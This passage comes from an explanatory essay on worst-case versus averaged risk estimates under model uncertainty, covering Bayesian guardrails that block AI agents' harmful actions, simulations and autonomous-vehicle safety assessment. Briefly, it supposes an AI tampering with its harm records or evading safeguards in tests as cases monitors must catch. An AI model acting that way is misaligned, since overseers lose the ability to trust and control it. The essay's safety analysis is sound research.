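If *p* is the prior probability of danger, release has an expected loss of 100*p* and delay has an expected loss of 20 − 10*p*. Both equal 18.18 at *p* = 2/11, or about 18.2%. The developer can get a smaller expected loss by releasing when *p* is lower and by delaying when *p* is higher. The least favourable prior therefore puts 2/11 on danger, and the right side of the equality is 18.18.

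If the developer must choose outright between releasing and delaying, the worst-case loss is 100 for releasing and 20 for delaying, so the worst-case rule is to delay. That loss of 20 is 1.82 more than the right side, so the equality fails.

If the developer releases with probability *r*, the expected cost is 20(1 − *r*) if the system is safe and 10 + 90*r* if it is dangerous. At *r* = 1/11 both are 18.18. A higher *r* costs more if the system is dangerous, and a lower *r* costs more if it is safe, so 18.18 is the lowest worst-case expected cost and the two sides are equal. This fits a theorem in Hoff's notes. If a rule is optimal under some prior, and its average loss under that prior equals its highest loss under any model, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

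The prior reproduces the worst-case guarantee but doesn't determine which action achieves it. When the probability of danger is 2/11, release, delay and every lottery between them have the same expected loss. A Bayesian who adopted this prior could therefore release the system outright, with a loss of 100 if it turned out to be dangerous.

Few regulators would let a developer decide by drawing one ticket out of eleven. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that randomising never lowers the expected loss against a single known distribution, so a Bayesian gains nothing from the lottery either. It helps the worst-case analyst only because the state of the world cannot depend on which ticket is drawn. If it could, delaying would again be the best plan, with a loss of 20.

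### A prior built from the stakes

Suppose release costs *H* if the system is dangerous, and delay costs *D* if it is safe and *d* if it is dangerous. If *d* is smaller than both *H* and *D*, the least favourable probability of danger is

p* = D / (H + D − d).

Nothing in this formula is evidence about the system.

| Costs | Least favourable probability of danger | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18.2% | 18.18 |
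| Needless delay costs 40 instead of 20 | 30.8% | 30.77 |
| Dangerous release costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 2.0% | 19.80 |

The prior on danger rises to about 31% when the loss from needless delay increases, and falls to 2% when the catastrophe becomes ten times worse. Neither change reflects new evidence about the danger. Reading these figures as estimates would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that the system had become safer because it could do more harm.

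In a choice between two actions like this one, the least favourable prior is the break-even point. A developer who puts the probability of danger above 18.2% should delay, and one who puts it lower should release. A report could usefully publish 18.2% as this threshold, but not as anyone's belief about the system.

The same holds when the evidence narrows the range of probabilities. Take the two models from earlier, which put the probability of danger at 0.1% and 25%. The least favourable prior puts about 73% of its weight on the pessimistic model, because that makes the overall probability of danger 18.2%. If needless delay costs 40, the break-even point is 30.8%, which is higher than either model's probability, so the least favourable prior puts all its weight on the pessimistic model. The worst-case rule does not always favour delay. In this case it favours release, because release costs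 at most 25 on average and delay can cost almost 40.

Grünwald and Dawid prove a general result of this kind. They define the generalised entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss any action can achieve against it. Under regularity conditions, the best action against the distribution with the highest generalised entropy in a convex set also minimises the worst-case expected loss over that set. Which distribution this is depends on the loss function, even when the evidence is the same. For example, we might know only that the probability of danger lies between 0.1% and 25%. For a forecaster whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, generalised entropy is highest at 25%, the value closest to an even chance. For the developer in the original example, it is highest at 18.2%.

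### When the conditions fail

A staged release can replace the lottery if losses change linearly with the share of users who get access. Giving the system to one user in eleven then produces a loss of 18.18 whether it is safe or dangerous, so the developer doesn't have to randomise. But if a single malicious user can do the full damage, any release of a dangerous system produces a loss of 100. The developer then minimises the worst-case loss by giving access to nobody, and that loss is 20. Under the prior of 2/11, giving access to nobody or to everybody has an expected loss of 18.18, and every share in between has a higher one. This violates Sion's convexity condition for actions, and the gap between 20 and 18.18 returns. Whether a real release decision satisfies the equality without a lottery therefore depends on how harm grows with access.

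The continuity conditions matter too. In Sion's counterexample, each side picks a number between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as the severity of a hazard and the setting of a safeguard. The loss is 0 if the safeguard is fully off and the severity is below a half, or if it is fully on and the severity is a half or more. Otherwise the loss is 1. Someone who knows the severity can always get a loss of 0, but someone who must set the safeguard first cannot guarantee a loss below 1. Both convexity conditions hold, but continuity fails because, with the safeguard fully on, the loss drops from 1 to 0 as the severity reaches a half.

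*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1949) applies the theory of zero-sum games to decisions based on data. Wald's earlier theory required the set of candidate distributions to be compact, which excludes even the set of normal distributions with a variance of one, because their means can be arbitrarily large. It also required the loss to vary continuously with the true distribution, which excludes a loss of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The 1949 paper proves that minimax solutions exist without the continuity requirement. The proof also drops compactness for discrete data and replaces it with a weaker condition for continuous data.

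But a least favourable prior need not exist. Suppose needless delay costs 40 and the model set is an infinite list whose probabilities of danger are 24%, 24.9%, 24.99% and so on. Release is the best action under every model, and its cost approaches 25 without reaching it. If we replace the maximum with the supremum, both sides of the equality are 25, but every prior gives less than 25.

### Sets of priors

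An analyst who can't defend a single prior but doesn't want to consider every possible one can use a set of priors, which statisticians call Γ. The *Γ-minimax* rule is to calculate each action's average loss under every prior in Γ, then choose the action whose highest average loss is lowest. Lim (2026) notes in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making if Γ contains a single prior, and the ordinary worst-case rule if Γ contains all of them.

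Economists reached a similar rule by asking what a person's choices reveal. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1989, start from a ranking of uncertain options and impose a few axioms on it. Most of these are standard, for example that the ranking is complete and transitive. Two are distinctive:

- *Certainty-independence*: blending two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. The usual independence axiom demands this for blends with any option, including an uncertain one.
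- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between two options, a blend of them is at least as good as either, because one can offset the other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's ranking of options satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. With losses in place of utilities, this is the worst-case rule. They connect the theorem to Wald, who considered a minimax solution reasonable in general when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

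The theorem derives the set of models from a person's choices, so it doesn't show that these are the models experts find plausible. A cautious person with little doubt about which probabilities are right may make the same choices as a bolder person with a lot of doubt. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate this doubt from people's attitudes to it. Nehring (2016) similarly warns that when theorists treat the matter as one of taste, they tend to lose sight of ambiguity itself and see only aversion to it. A regulator who cites the axioms to defend a worst case over five particular models still has to justify choosing those five.

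### Between the average and the worst case

Several criteria lie between the two extremes. In the table, R(θ) is the probability of catastrophe under model θ, M is the highest such probability, and ν gives equal weight to the models at 0.1% and 25%.

| Criterion | Formula | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | ∫ R dν | 12.55% |
| Contaminated prior, ε = 20% | (1 − ε) ∫ R dν + εM | 15.0% |
| Worst prior within divergence *c* = 0.1 of ν | sup { ∫ R dμ : KL(μ‖ν) ≤ c } | 18.0% |
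| Smooth ambiguity aversion, κ = 10 | (1/κ) log ∫ exp(κR) dν | 18.9% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, κ = 100 | as above | 24.3% |
| Worst case | M | 25% |

*Contamination* keeps the base prior with weight 1 − ε and assigns the remaining ε to any prior. Here the figure is highest, at 15.0%, when the extra 20% goes to the pessimistic model, for a total weight of 60%, and lowest, at 10.1%, when it goes to the optimistic model. An analyst can therefore report this range and say how much doubt about the prior it reflects. This is a case of Γ-minimax in which the set contains every prior with between 40% and 60% on the pessimistic model.

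Another approach limits the set to priors close to the base prior. It uses a standard measure of how far a prior μ departs from the base prior ν, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ log(μ/ν). At a limit of 0.1, the weight on the pessimistic model can rise from 50% to about 72%. At a limit of log 2 (about 0.69), the weight can reach 100%, and the prior-averaged estimate then equals the worst case.

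*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) applies this kind of limit to market models rather than to weights on a short list. The investor maximises expected logarithmic utility in the worst case over all models within a given divergence of a reference model. Up to a threshold, the doubtful investor holds exactly the same portfolio as someone who trusts the reference model but is more averse to risk, so an observer who saw only the portfolio couldn't tell the two apart. With US returns from 1926 to 2026, doubt about the mean return that spans its 95% confidence interval raises the investor's effective risk aversion from 1 to about 1.8. Beyond the threshold, the investor holds no risky assets at all.

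*Smooth ambiguity aversion* uses every model's risk but gives extra influence to high ones. Klibanoff and colleagues rank options by

∫ φ(expected utility under θ) dν(θ),

where the function φ describes the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person is a Bayesian. If φ is concave, the person dislikes not knowing which expected utility is right. One of their examples is a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has some belief about how credible each expert is.

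An earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), considers a person whose attitude to ambiguity stays the same when every outcome improves by an equal amount of utility. Then φ must be a straight line or an exponential, and aversion to ambiguity gives φ(x) = −(1/κ) exp(−κx) with κ > 0. Treating risk as negative utility turns this into −(1/κ) exp(κR). The equivalent known risk r satisfies exp(κr) = ∫ exp(κR) dν, and taking logarithms gives the formula in the table.

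As κ approaches zero, the figure approaches the average of 12.55%. When κ is large, it is close to M − (1/κ) log(1/*w*), where *w* is the weight on the worst model. At κ = 100, a weight of 50% gives 24.3% and a weight of 1% gives 20.4%, so the weight still has some effect. As κ grows without limit, the figure approaches 25% for any positive weight. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that maxmin expected utility is the limit of their model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

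A developer's decision to release the system can depend on κ. With the original costs, expressed as fractions of 100, and equal weights on the two models, release is better when κ is below about 9.9 and delay is better when it is above. An analyst can't observe κ directly but can infer it by asking a decision-maker what known risk would be as bad as an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 25%. An answer of 18.9% implies a κ of 10.

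It is harder to say where the prior in this model comes from. Klibanoff and colleagues derive it from preferences over bets on which probability distribution is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead base the smooth model on preferences over ordinary uncertain options. They study a special case in which the decision-maker believes data can reveal the true distribution. This assumption suits repeated events, such as insurance claims, much better than a catastrophe that can happen only once.

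### The Bayesian objections

Bayesians object that the worst case ignores how credible each model is. The intermediate criteria take credibility into account only by bringing back a prior, or at least limits on one. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that it is sometimes natural to draw a sharp boundary between models that count fully and models that don't count at all, because the rules of a problem can make certain probabilities exactly zero. Their example is the Monty Hall game, in which a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door and offers the contestant a switch. But no such rule would put a 25% forecast of AI catastrophe inside the set of models and a 30% forecast outside it.

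Grünwald and Halpern also reply that minimax rules are less pessimistic than people think, because they often agree with Bayesian decisions under a maximum-entropy prior. In the Monty Hall game, the minimax rule gives the solution most people recommend. This reply is weaker for rare catastrophes, because when every plausible probability of catastrophe is below 50%, the maximum-entropy choice is the highest probability, which is also the most pessimistic.

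A more serious objection is that a plan that is optimal under the worst-case rule may no longer be optimal once new data arrive, whereas an optimal Bayesian plan remains so. The worst-case rule therefore has two versions. *Ex ante* Γ-minimax chooses a complete plan before the data arrive, and *conditional* Γ-minimax chooses an action afterwards, using the updated set of distributions.

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of danger is 12%. The expected loss is 12 from release and 18.8 from delay, so the developer plans to release. A test will flag half of all such systems, but nobody knows how a flag is related to danger. The flagged half might contain all the dangerous systems or none of them. After either test result, the probability of danger could therefore be anything from 0 to 24%.

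The worst-case loss is now 24 for release and 20 for delay, so a conditional rule without lotteries delays the system whatever the test shows. The ex ante rule would have released it either way. A developer who knew they would follow the conditional rule would accept up to 6.8 units of extra loss to avoid running the test.

Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals as a confusion between two games against a bookmaker. The ex ante plan is right if the bookmaker chooses a distribution before the observation, and the conditional rule is right if the bookmaker chooses after seeing it. In the example, the conditional rule guards against flagged systems being the dangerous ones after a flag, and against unflagged systems being the dangerous ones after no flag. These two worst cases cannot both be correct. The reversal is a mistake if the link between the test and the danger is fixed in advance,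 and would make sense only if an opponent could change that link after seeing the result.

A condition that economists call *rectangularity* removes the conflict. A set is rectangular if it includes every combination of its possible probabilities for the observations with its possible beliefs after each one. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, if the set is rectangular and every observation is possible, an action is minimax before the observation exactly when it is minimax afterwards. But to be rectangular, the developer's set must include a case where the probability of danger is 24% with or without a flag, and one where it is zero either way. The overall probability of danger can then be anything from 0 to 24%, so the developer loses the single figure that everyone agreed on.

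Lim finds the same problem when analysts know how the data arise but are unsure of the prior. In one example, a policy's effect in a study is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The analyst also believes that the average effect in the target population is zero. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore calculates a worst-case expected loss of zero for always approving the policy. If the data reveal the study effect perfectly, an analyst using the conditional rule assumes a target effect of −3 when the study effect is −2, and 1 when it is 2. These effects average to −1, a loss of 1, although no prior that the analyst accepts contains both. If the only options are always approving and always rejecting, the analyst switches from approving to rejecting when the data improve.

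Lim concludes that analysts should use the conditional rule only if averaging the updated sets over the possible data gives back the original set. This happens exactly when the analyst can choose beliefs separately within each group of possibilities that the data cannot distinguish. Requiring the effects to average to zero across groups violates this condition, but some common sets satisfy it, including a version of contamination that applies within each group. The objection therefore applies to careless updating of sets, not to every use of them. Because of it, an analyst who reports a worst case should also say when the decision-maker commits to a plan.

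### The case for the worst case

Defenders of worst-case rules often begin with a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg, described by Gilboa and Schmeidler. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on urn A to the same bet on urn B, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can justify this preference, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely. The worst-case rule can justify it if the share of either colour in urn B may be as low as 40%. A $100 bet on either colour is then worth $40 on average in the worst case, while the same bet on urn A is worth $50.

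These choices show that many people dislike unknown odds, but not that they should. Klibanoff and colleagues call the normative case debatable, though they think many people would stand by their choices after reflection. Even people who stand by them need not care only about the worst case. Suppose urn B is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 black balls. Under the smooth formula with κ = 10, a bet on either colour is as bad as a known 68% chance of losing, compared with 50% for urn A. The formula therefore also ranks urn A higher, and it still uses a prior.

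A person can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes the chance of winning with urn B 50% whatever it contains. The developer's one-in-eleven lottery is the same kind of hedge, and the axiom of uncertainty aversion allows for such hedging. The preference for urn A is therefore strongest for decisions that no one can hedge, which would include releasing a system that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe.

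The other main defence of using the worst case is that a precise prior is arbitrary. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys work on beliefs that no single Bayesian prior can express, and our belief about how likely a pessimistic model of AI is to be true seems to be one of them. The prior-averaged estimate depends almost entirely on the weight given to that model. But the worst case depends on where we draw the boundary of the model set, which is also arbitrary.

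A Bayesian often doesn't need a precise weight to make a decision. With the original losses, release is better than delay as long as the pessimistic model has less than about 73% of the weight. Experts whose weights range from 10% to 60% disagree widely about the risk but should all release the system. If the loss from needless delay is 40, they should release it at any weight. The arbitrariness of the prior matters only when reasonable people would defend weights on both sides of the threshold.

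## What happens as data accumulate: bounds on harm and simulations

As data accumulate, the worst-case and average estimates of risk can converge. Each observation moves weight towards the models that predicted it best, and the updated weights form the *posterior*. The analyst can then drop models that have lost nearly all their weight.

Suppose a component's failure rate is 0.1% under one model and 25% under another, and an engineer can test the component repeatedly. If the models start with equal weights, 20 tests without a failure reduce the pessimistic model's weight from 50% to 0.3% and the average failure rate from 12.55% to 0.18%. The worst case stays at 25% as long as the pessimistic model is in the set. If the engineer drops every model with less than 1% of the weight, the worst case falls to 0.1%, but the engineer then needs some assurance that the dropped model isn't the true one.

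### Keeping the true model in the set

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers such an assurance for a *guardrail*, a program that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. Suppose several theories are compatible with the data and one of them is right, but we don't know which. Following the majority can miss a danger if the right theory is in the minority. The highest estimate of harm is safe to rely on because it can't be lower than the right theory's estimate. The guardrail uses the posterior to discount implausible theories.

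Their set-up has a finite or countable list of models. Model *i* has prior weight P(i) and posterior weight P(i | Z) after observations Z. Under model *i*, the proposed action causes harm with probability h_i. The true model is i*, with harm probability h*, and its prior weight P(i*) must be above zero.

In the easier case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The log of the ratio of the true model's posterior weight to a rival's then grows with each observation, on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If all the models are distinct, the posterior concentrates on the true one, which eventually has the highest weight. From then on, the model with the largest product P(i | Z)h_i has a harm probability of at least h*, the true model's harm probability, because its product is no smaller than the true model's and its weight is no larger. The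 analyst can't tell from the theorem when this point has been reached.

An agent changes its behavior as it learns, so its observations are not independent draws, and the posterior may never concentrate on the true model. Proposition 4.2 gives a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δP(i*). The proof uses the inverse of that weight, which starts at 1/P(i*) and never rises in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

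The limit is close to the best possible. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 1% and gives the first observation a 5% chance of being 1, while a rival model has the remaining 99% and gives it a 100% chance. Under both models, every later observation is a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 1, the true model's weight drops to about 0.05% and stays there, because both models predict the later data equally well.

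### The posterior-weighted bound

Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every proposed action,

h* ≤ sup_i P(i | Z) h_i / (δ P(i*)).

The supremum includes the true model. Its posterior weight is at least δP(i*), so its term is at least h*. For P(i*) = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the denominator δP(i*) is 0.0005.

| Posterior weight of a model | Its probability of harm | Its term in the bound |
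|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 50% | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 1,000% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 198% |

A model with a weight of one in a million can assign harm a 50% probability and still contribute only 0.1% to the bound. But a leading model that assigns harm a 0.1% probability gives a term of 198%, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The averaged risk is the sum of the same products P(i | Z)h_i, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. Therefore, h* is at most the averaged risk divided by δP(i*), with the same probability of 1 − δ. A developer who wants the true probability of harm to be below 1% could use the average instead of the worst case, but only if the average is below five in a million, a limit 2,000 times stricter.

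### The plausible set

Proposition 4.5 gives a more useful bound by taking an ordinary worst case over a smaller set of models. The analyst ranks the models from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, an α of 5% keeps the first three models, and an α of 0.5% keeps the first four.

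If α is smaller than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in this set at all times (Proposition 4.4), because its weight never falls below δP(i*) and the combined weight in the comparison never exceeds 1. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability of harm under any model in the set.

Evidence now limits which models count towards the worst case, but the prior also affects that limit. The cutoff must be below δ × P(i*), where P(i*) is the weight the analyst gave to the true model before seeing any data, and δ is the largest chance that an unlucky run of data will push the true model out of the set. Since nobody knows which model is true, the analyst needs a lower bound on P(i*). With 100 equally weighted models, P(i*) is 1% whichever is true, so for δ = 5% the cutoff must be below 0.05%. With a million, the cutoff must be 10,000 times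 lower, and the set can keep far more alarming models. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% also widens the set, because it lowers the cutoff fifty-fold.

More data cannot always distinguish two models. Bengio and colleagues compare a model in which "harm" means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both models predict the same data, so their relative weights stay the same. With a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to include both. If the first model counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

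### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has up to ten features, and its mean reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a model, and the agent starts with equal weights on them. A reward above a set threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The threshold is roughly the mean reward of the best action in a typical episode, so high-reward actions tend to be dangerous.

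An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 episodes. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a limit C, and ends the episode if it has blocked every action.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True model (an ideal that no real guardrail could use) | Near zero at low C, frequent at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
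| Posterior average | None at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true model at higher C |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher at first, but early explosions reduce it at C = 10% |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher C | Low, because it blocks almost every action |
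| Largest product P(i \| Z)h_i | Few | Low |

Even the true model does badly at C = 10% because the risk builds up over repeated steps. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

Using the plausible set therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this test. When it made the agent much safer, it also made the agent so cautious that it could do very little. But the simulation is unusually favorable to averaging, because it draws the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent uses as its prior, which nobody can arrange for a prior over models of AI catastrophe.

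The theory is also of little help in choosing α here. Each model has a prior weight of about 0.1%, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.005%. With larger values of α, in a separate test without guardrails, the highest estimate in the plausible set was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theory guarantees. However, safer actions accounted for this good overall record. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

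### Caution within a single mixture

Several later proposals keep a single mixture and add caution by other means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that maintains a posterior over theories, because a system that commits to one explanation can be wrong and overconfident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, using a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

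That prediction is an average over the whole posterior. A model with 1% of the weight and a harm probability of 50% adds half a percentage point to it, whereas the plausible set in the earlier example would include this model, making the worst-case estimate at least 50%. The 2026 paper's safety theorem is about whether training is likely to produce a dangerous predictor. It measures danger relative to the posterior, not the true distribution, and excludes harm from errors caused by too little data. It therefore does not replace the 2024 bound on harm under the true model.

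Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent with a single mixture cautious by including large negative rewards in the mixture. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but in some of the mixture's environments the reward can drop to −L. If the mixture gives probability *q* to receiving −L from now on, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)*q*. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, so it must do so if *q* is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% is enough. An earlier agent by Cohen and Marcus Hutter instead relied on a worst case over models of the world to make it cautious.

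The expected number of these safety handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the agent's discount factor and w is the prior weight on the true environment. For L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1%, this is about 920,000 steps. This bound is large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the run. The agent also calls on a mentor at random, less and less often, to learn better strategies.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never cause a given type of event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The agent also avoids harmless new events, since it can't tell them from dangerous ones. No computer can run the idealised version exactly.

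*Learning When Not to Learn* studies a learner that has no mentor. In each round, the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts and risks an arbitrarily large loss. It acts only within a trusted region where the evidence does not already establish harm. Its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and similar inputs have similar rewards. The second condition is hard to rely on for catastrophes, because small changes in circumstances may cause them.

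### The worst case over priors

Engineers who assess safety-critical software can often defend a few beliefs about its failure rate, but not a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* applies the conditional Γ-minimax rule to all the priors that fit those beliefs and reports the least favourable answer given the test data.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatal accident before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The developer's goal is a rate 100 times lower. Before road testing, the assessor believes only that the car meets this goal with probability θ and that no car can have a rate below some tiny minimum.

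The worst prior puts all its weight on two points. If there are no deaths, it puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate. For a goal ε, a claimed rate *p* and a required confidence *c*, the number of miles is approximately

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

| Method | Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics, from a RAND Corporation study | Not used | 275 million |
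| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 10% | 476 million |

The conservative method, which takes the worst case over priors, can thus require less testing than a classical method that ignores prior evidence, but it requires more once a death occurs. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, it needs 3.88 billion miles of testing, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million for the classical method.

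More data don't always bring this worst case closer to an ordinary Bayesian answer. However many miles the car drives safely, the method gives no confidence that the car's failure rate is below the goal, because one of the permitted priors assigns zero probability to rates below the goal. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst case does converge to the answer from a complete prior if the assessor assigns probabilities to finer and finer ranges of the failure rate.

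No single prior is the worst for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that an assessor who misunderstands this can be too optimistic while trying to be cautious. Suppose θ is 90% and the car has driven 10 million miles without a fatal accident. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers implies an expected rate of about 1.1 fatal accidents per billion miles. Another permitted prior, which puts the remaining 10% probability on a rate of one per 10 million miles, implies about 4.0. An assessor who reused the first prior to estimate the expected rate would therefore report just over a quarter of what the stated beliefs allow.

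Coarse records can cause a similar error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. A log may show four errors in 50,000 decisions without showing which were false alarms and which were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even conservative use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

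### Missing models and rare events

The guarantees from Bengio and colleagues fail if the true model has no prior weight. In one of their examples, a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only two models, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 70%, seeing ten more heads than tails gives odds of almost 4,800 to 1 for the heads-biased model, and the reverse is true for ten more tails. The posterior almost surely keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other. In other cases, it settles on the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That model may predict everyday data well and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe.

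Even when the true model is in the set, an absence of catastrophes is weak evidence. If one model has a harm rate of one in a million per trial and another has a rate of one in 10,000, the probability of 1,000 harmless trials is 99.9% under the first and 90.5% under the second, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The table starts from equal weights and uses δ = 5%, so the analyst can drop a model when its weight falls below about 2.5%.

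| Harmless trials | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the higher rate | Average rate, per million | Worst plausible rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 47.5% | 48.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 27.1% | 27.8 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 52 | 1.9% | 2.9 | 1 |
| 100,000 | About 20,000 | 0.005% | 1.0 | 1 |

The prior-averaged estimate and the worst plausible rate converge only after tens of thousands of trials under unchanged conditions. If the lower rate in each pair is the true one, the data separate the component models at 0.1% and 25% about 3,000 times faster per trial than the other pair. At 40,000 trials the average is higher than the worst plausible rate, because the average still includes the model the analyst has dropped from the plausible set.

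A single harmful trial would shift the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 100, but a guardrail is supposed to prevent that trial. Data can distinguish between models of a catastrophe sooner if the models also predict different rates for a more frequent event, such as an AI system evading its safeguards in harmless tests. The analyst then has to defend the assumed link between those tests and the catastrophe, because it cannot be checked against data until a catastrophe happens.

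## What numerical risk models show about averaging

When the risk measure is a probability or an expected loss, averaging the risks and averaging the models give the same number, which never exceeds the worst-case risk. For expected shortfall, which measures large losses, the two results can differ, and the averaged model can be riskier than every model in it.

### Expected shortfall and value at risk of a mixture

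Expected shortfall here is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. Under model A, the loss is always 10, so the expected shortfall is 10. Under model B, there is a 0.5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise no loss. Half of the worst 1% of cases therefore have a loss of 20 and half have none, so the expected shortfall is also 10. The average risk across the two models and the worst-case risk are both 10.

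An equal mixture of the two models gives a loss of 20 with probability 0.25%, a loss of 10 with probability 50%, and otherwise no loss. Its worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.25% with a loss of 20 and another 0.75% with a loss of 10. The expected shortfall is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5, a quarter more than the worst-case expected shortfall over the two models.

| Weight on B | Average of the risks | Worst case | Risk of the mixture |
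|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 14.95 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under B alone, half of the worst 1% of cases are harmless. Putting any weight on A replaces some of these with losses of 10, and a weight of 1% is enough to replace them all.

The mixture's expected shortfall can never be lower than the average of the models' expected shortfalls. For the worst fraction α of cases, expected shortfall under a model P is

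min over t of { t + E_P[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed t, the expression in braces is an expectation plus a constant, so its value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values under the models. Minimizing it under the mixture requires a single t for all the models, whereas minimizing it under each model separately allows a different t for each. The mixture's minimum is therefore at least the weighted average of the separate minimums.

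A mixture's value at risk can't exceed the highest value at risk under any of its models. Let m be that highest value, and α the chosen small probability. Under every model, the loss exceeds m with probability at most α. The mixture's probability of a loss above m is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also at most α. Value at risk is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α, so the mixture's value at risk is at most m.

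The mixture's value at risk can still fall on either side of the average of the models' values at risk. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, equal weights put it above the average. With 10% of the weight on the pessimistic model, the average is 0.1. But the mixture then gives catastrophe a probability of 2.59%, which is below the 5% level, so its value at risk is 0. A regulator relying on that figure would see no risk, although the pessimistic model gives catastrophe a 25% probability.

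The right expected shortfall is 10 or 12.5, depending on the question. If either A or B is correct, the expected shortfall under that model is 10. Someone who doesn't know which is correct and gives them equal weight faces the averaged distribution, which has an expected shortfall of 12.5. The worst case over the two models is an upper limit on the expected shortfall under the correct model, but not on that of the averaged distribution.

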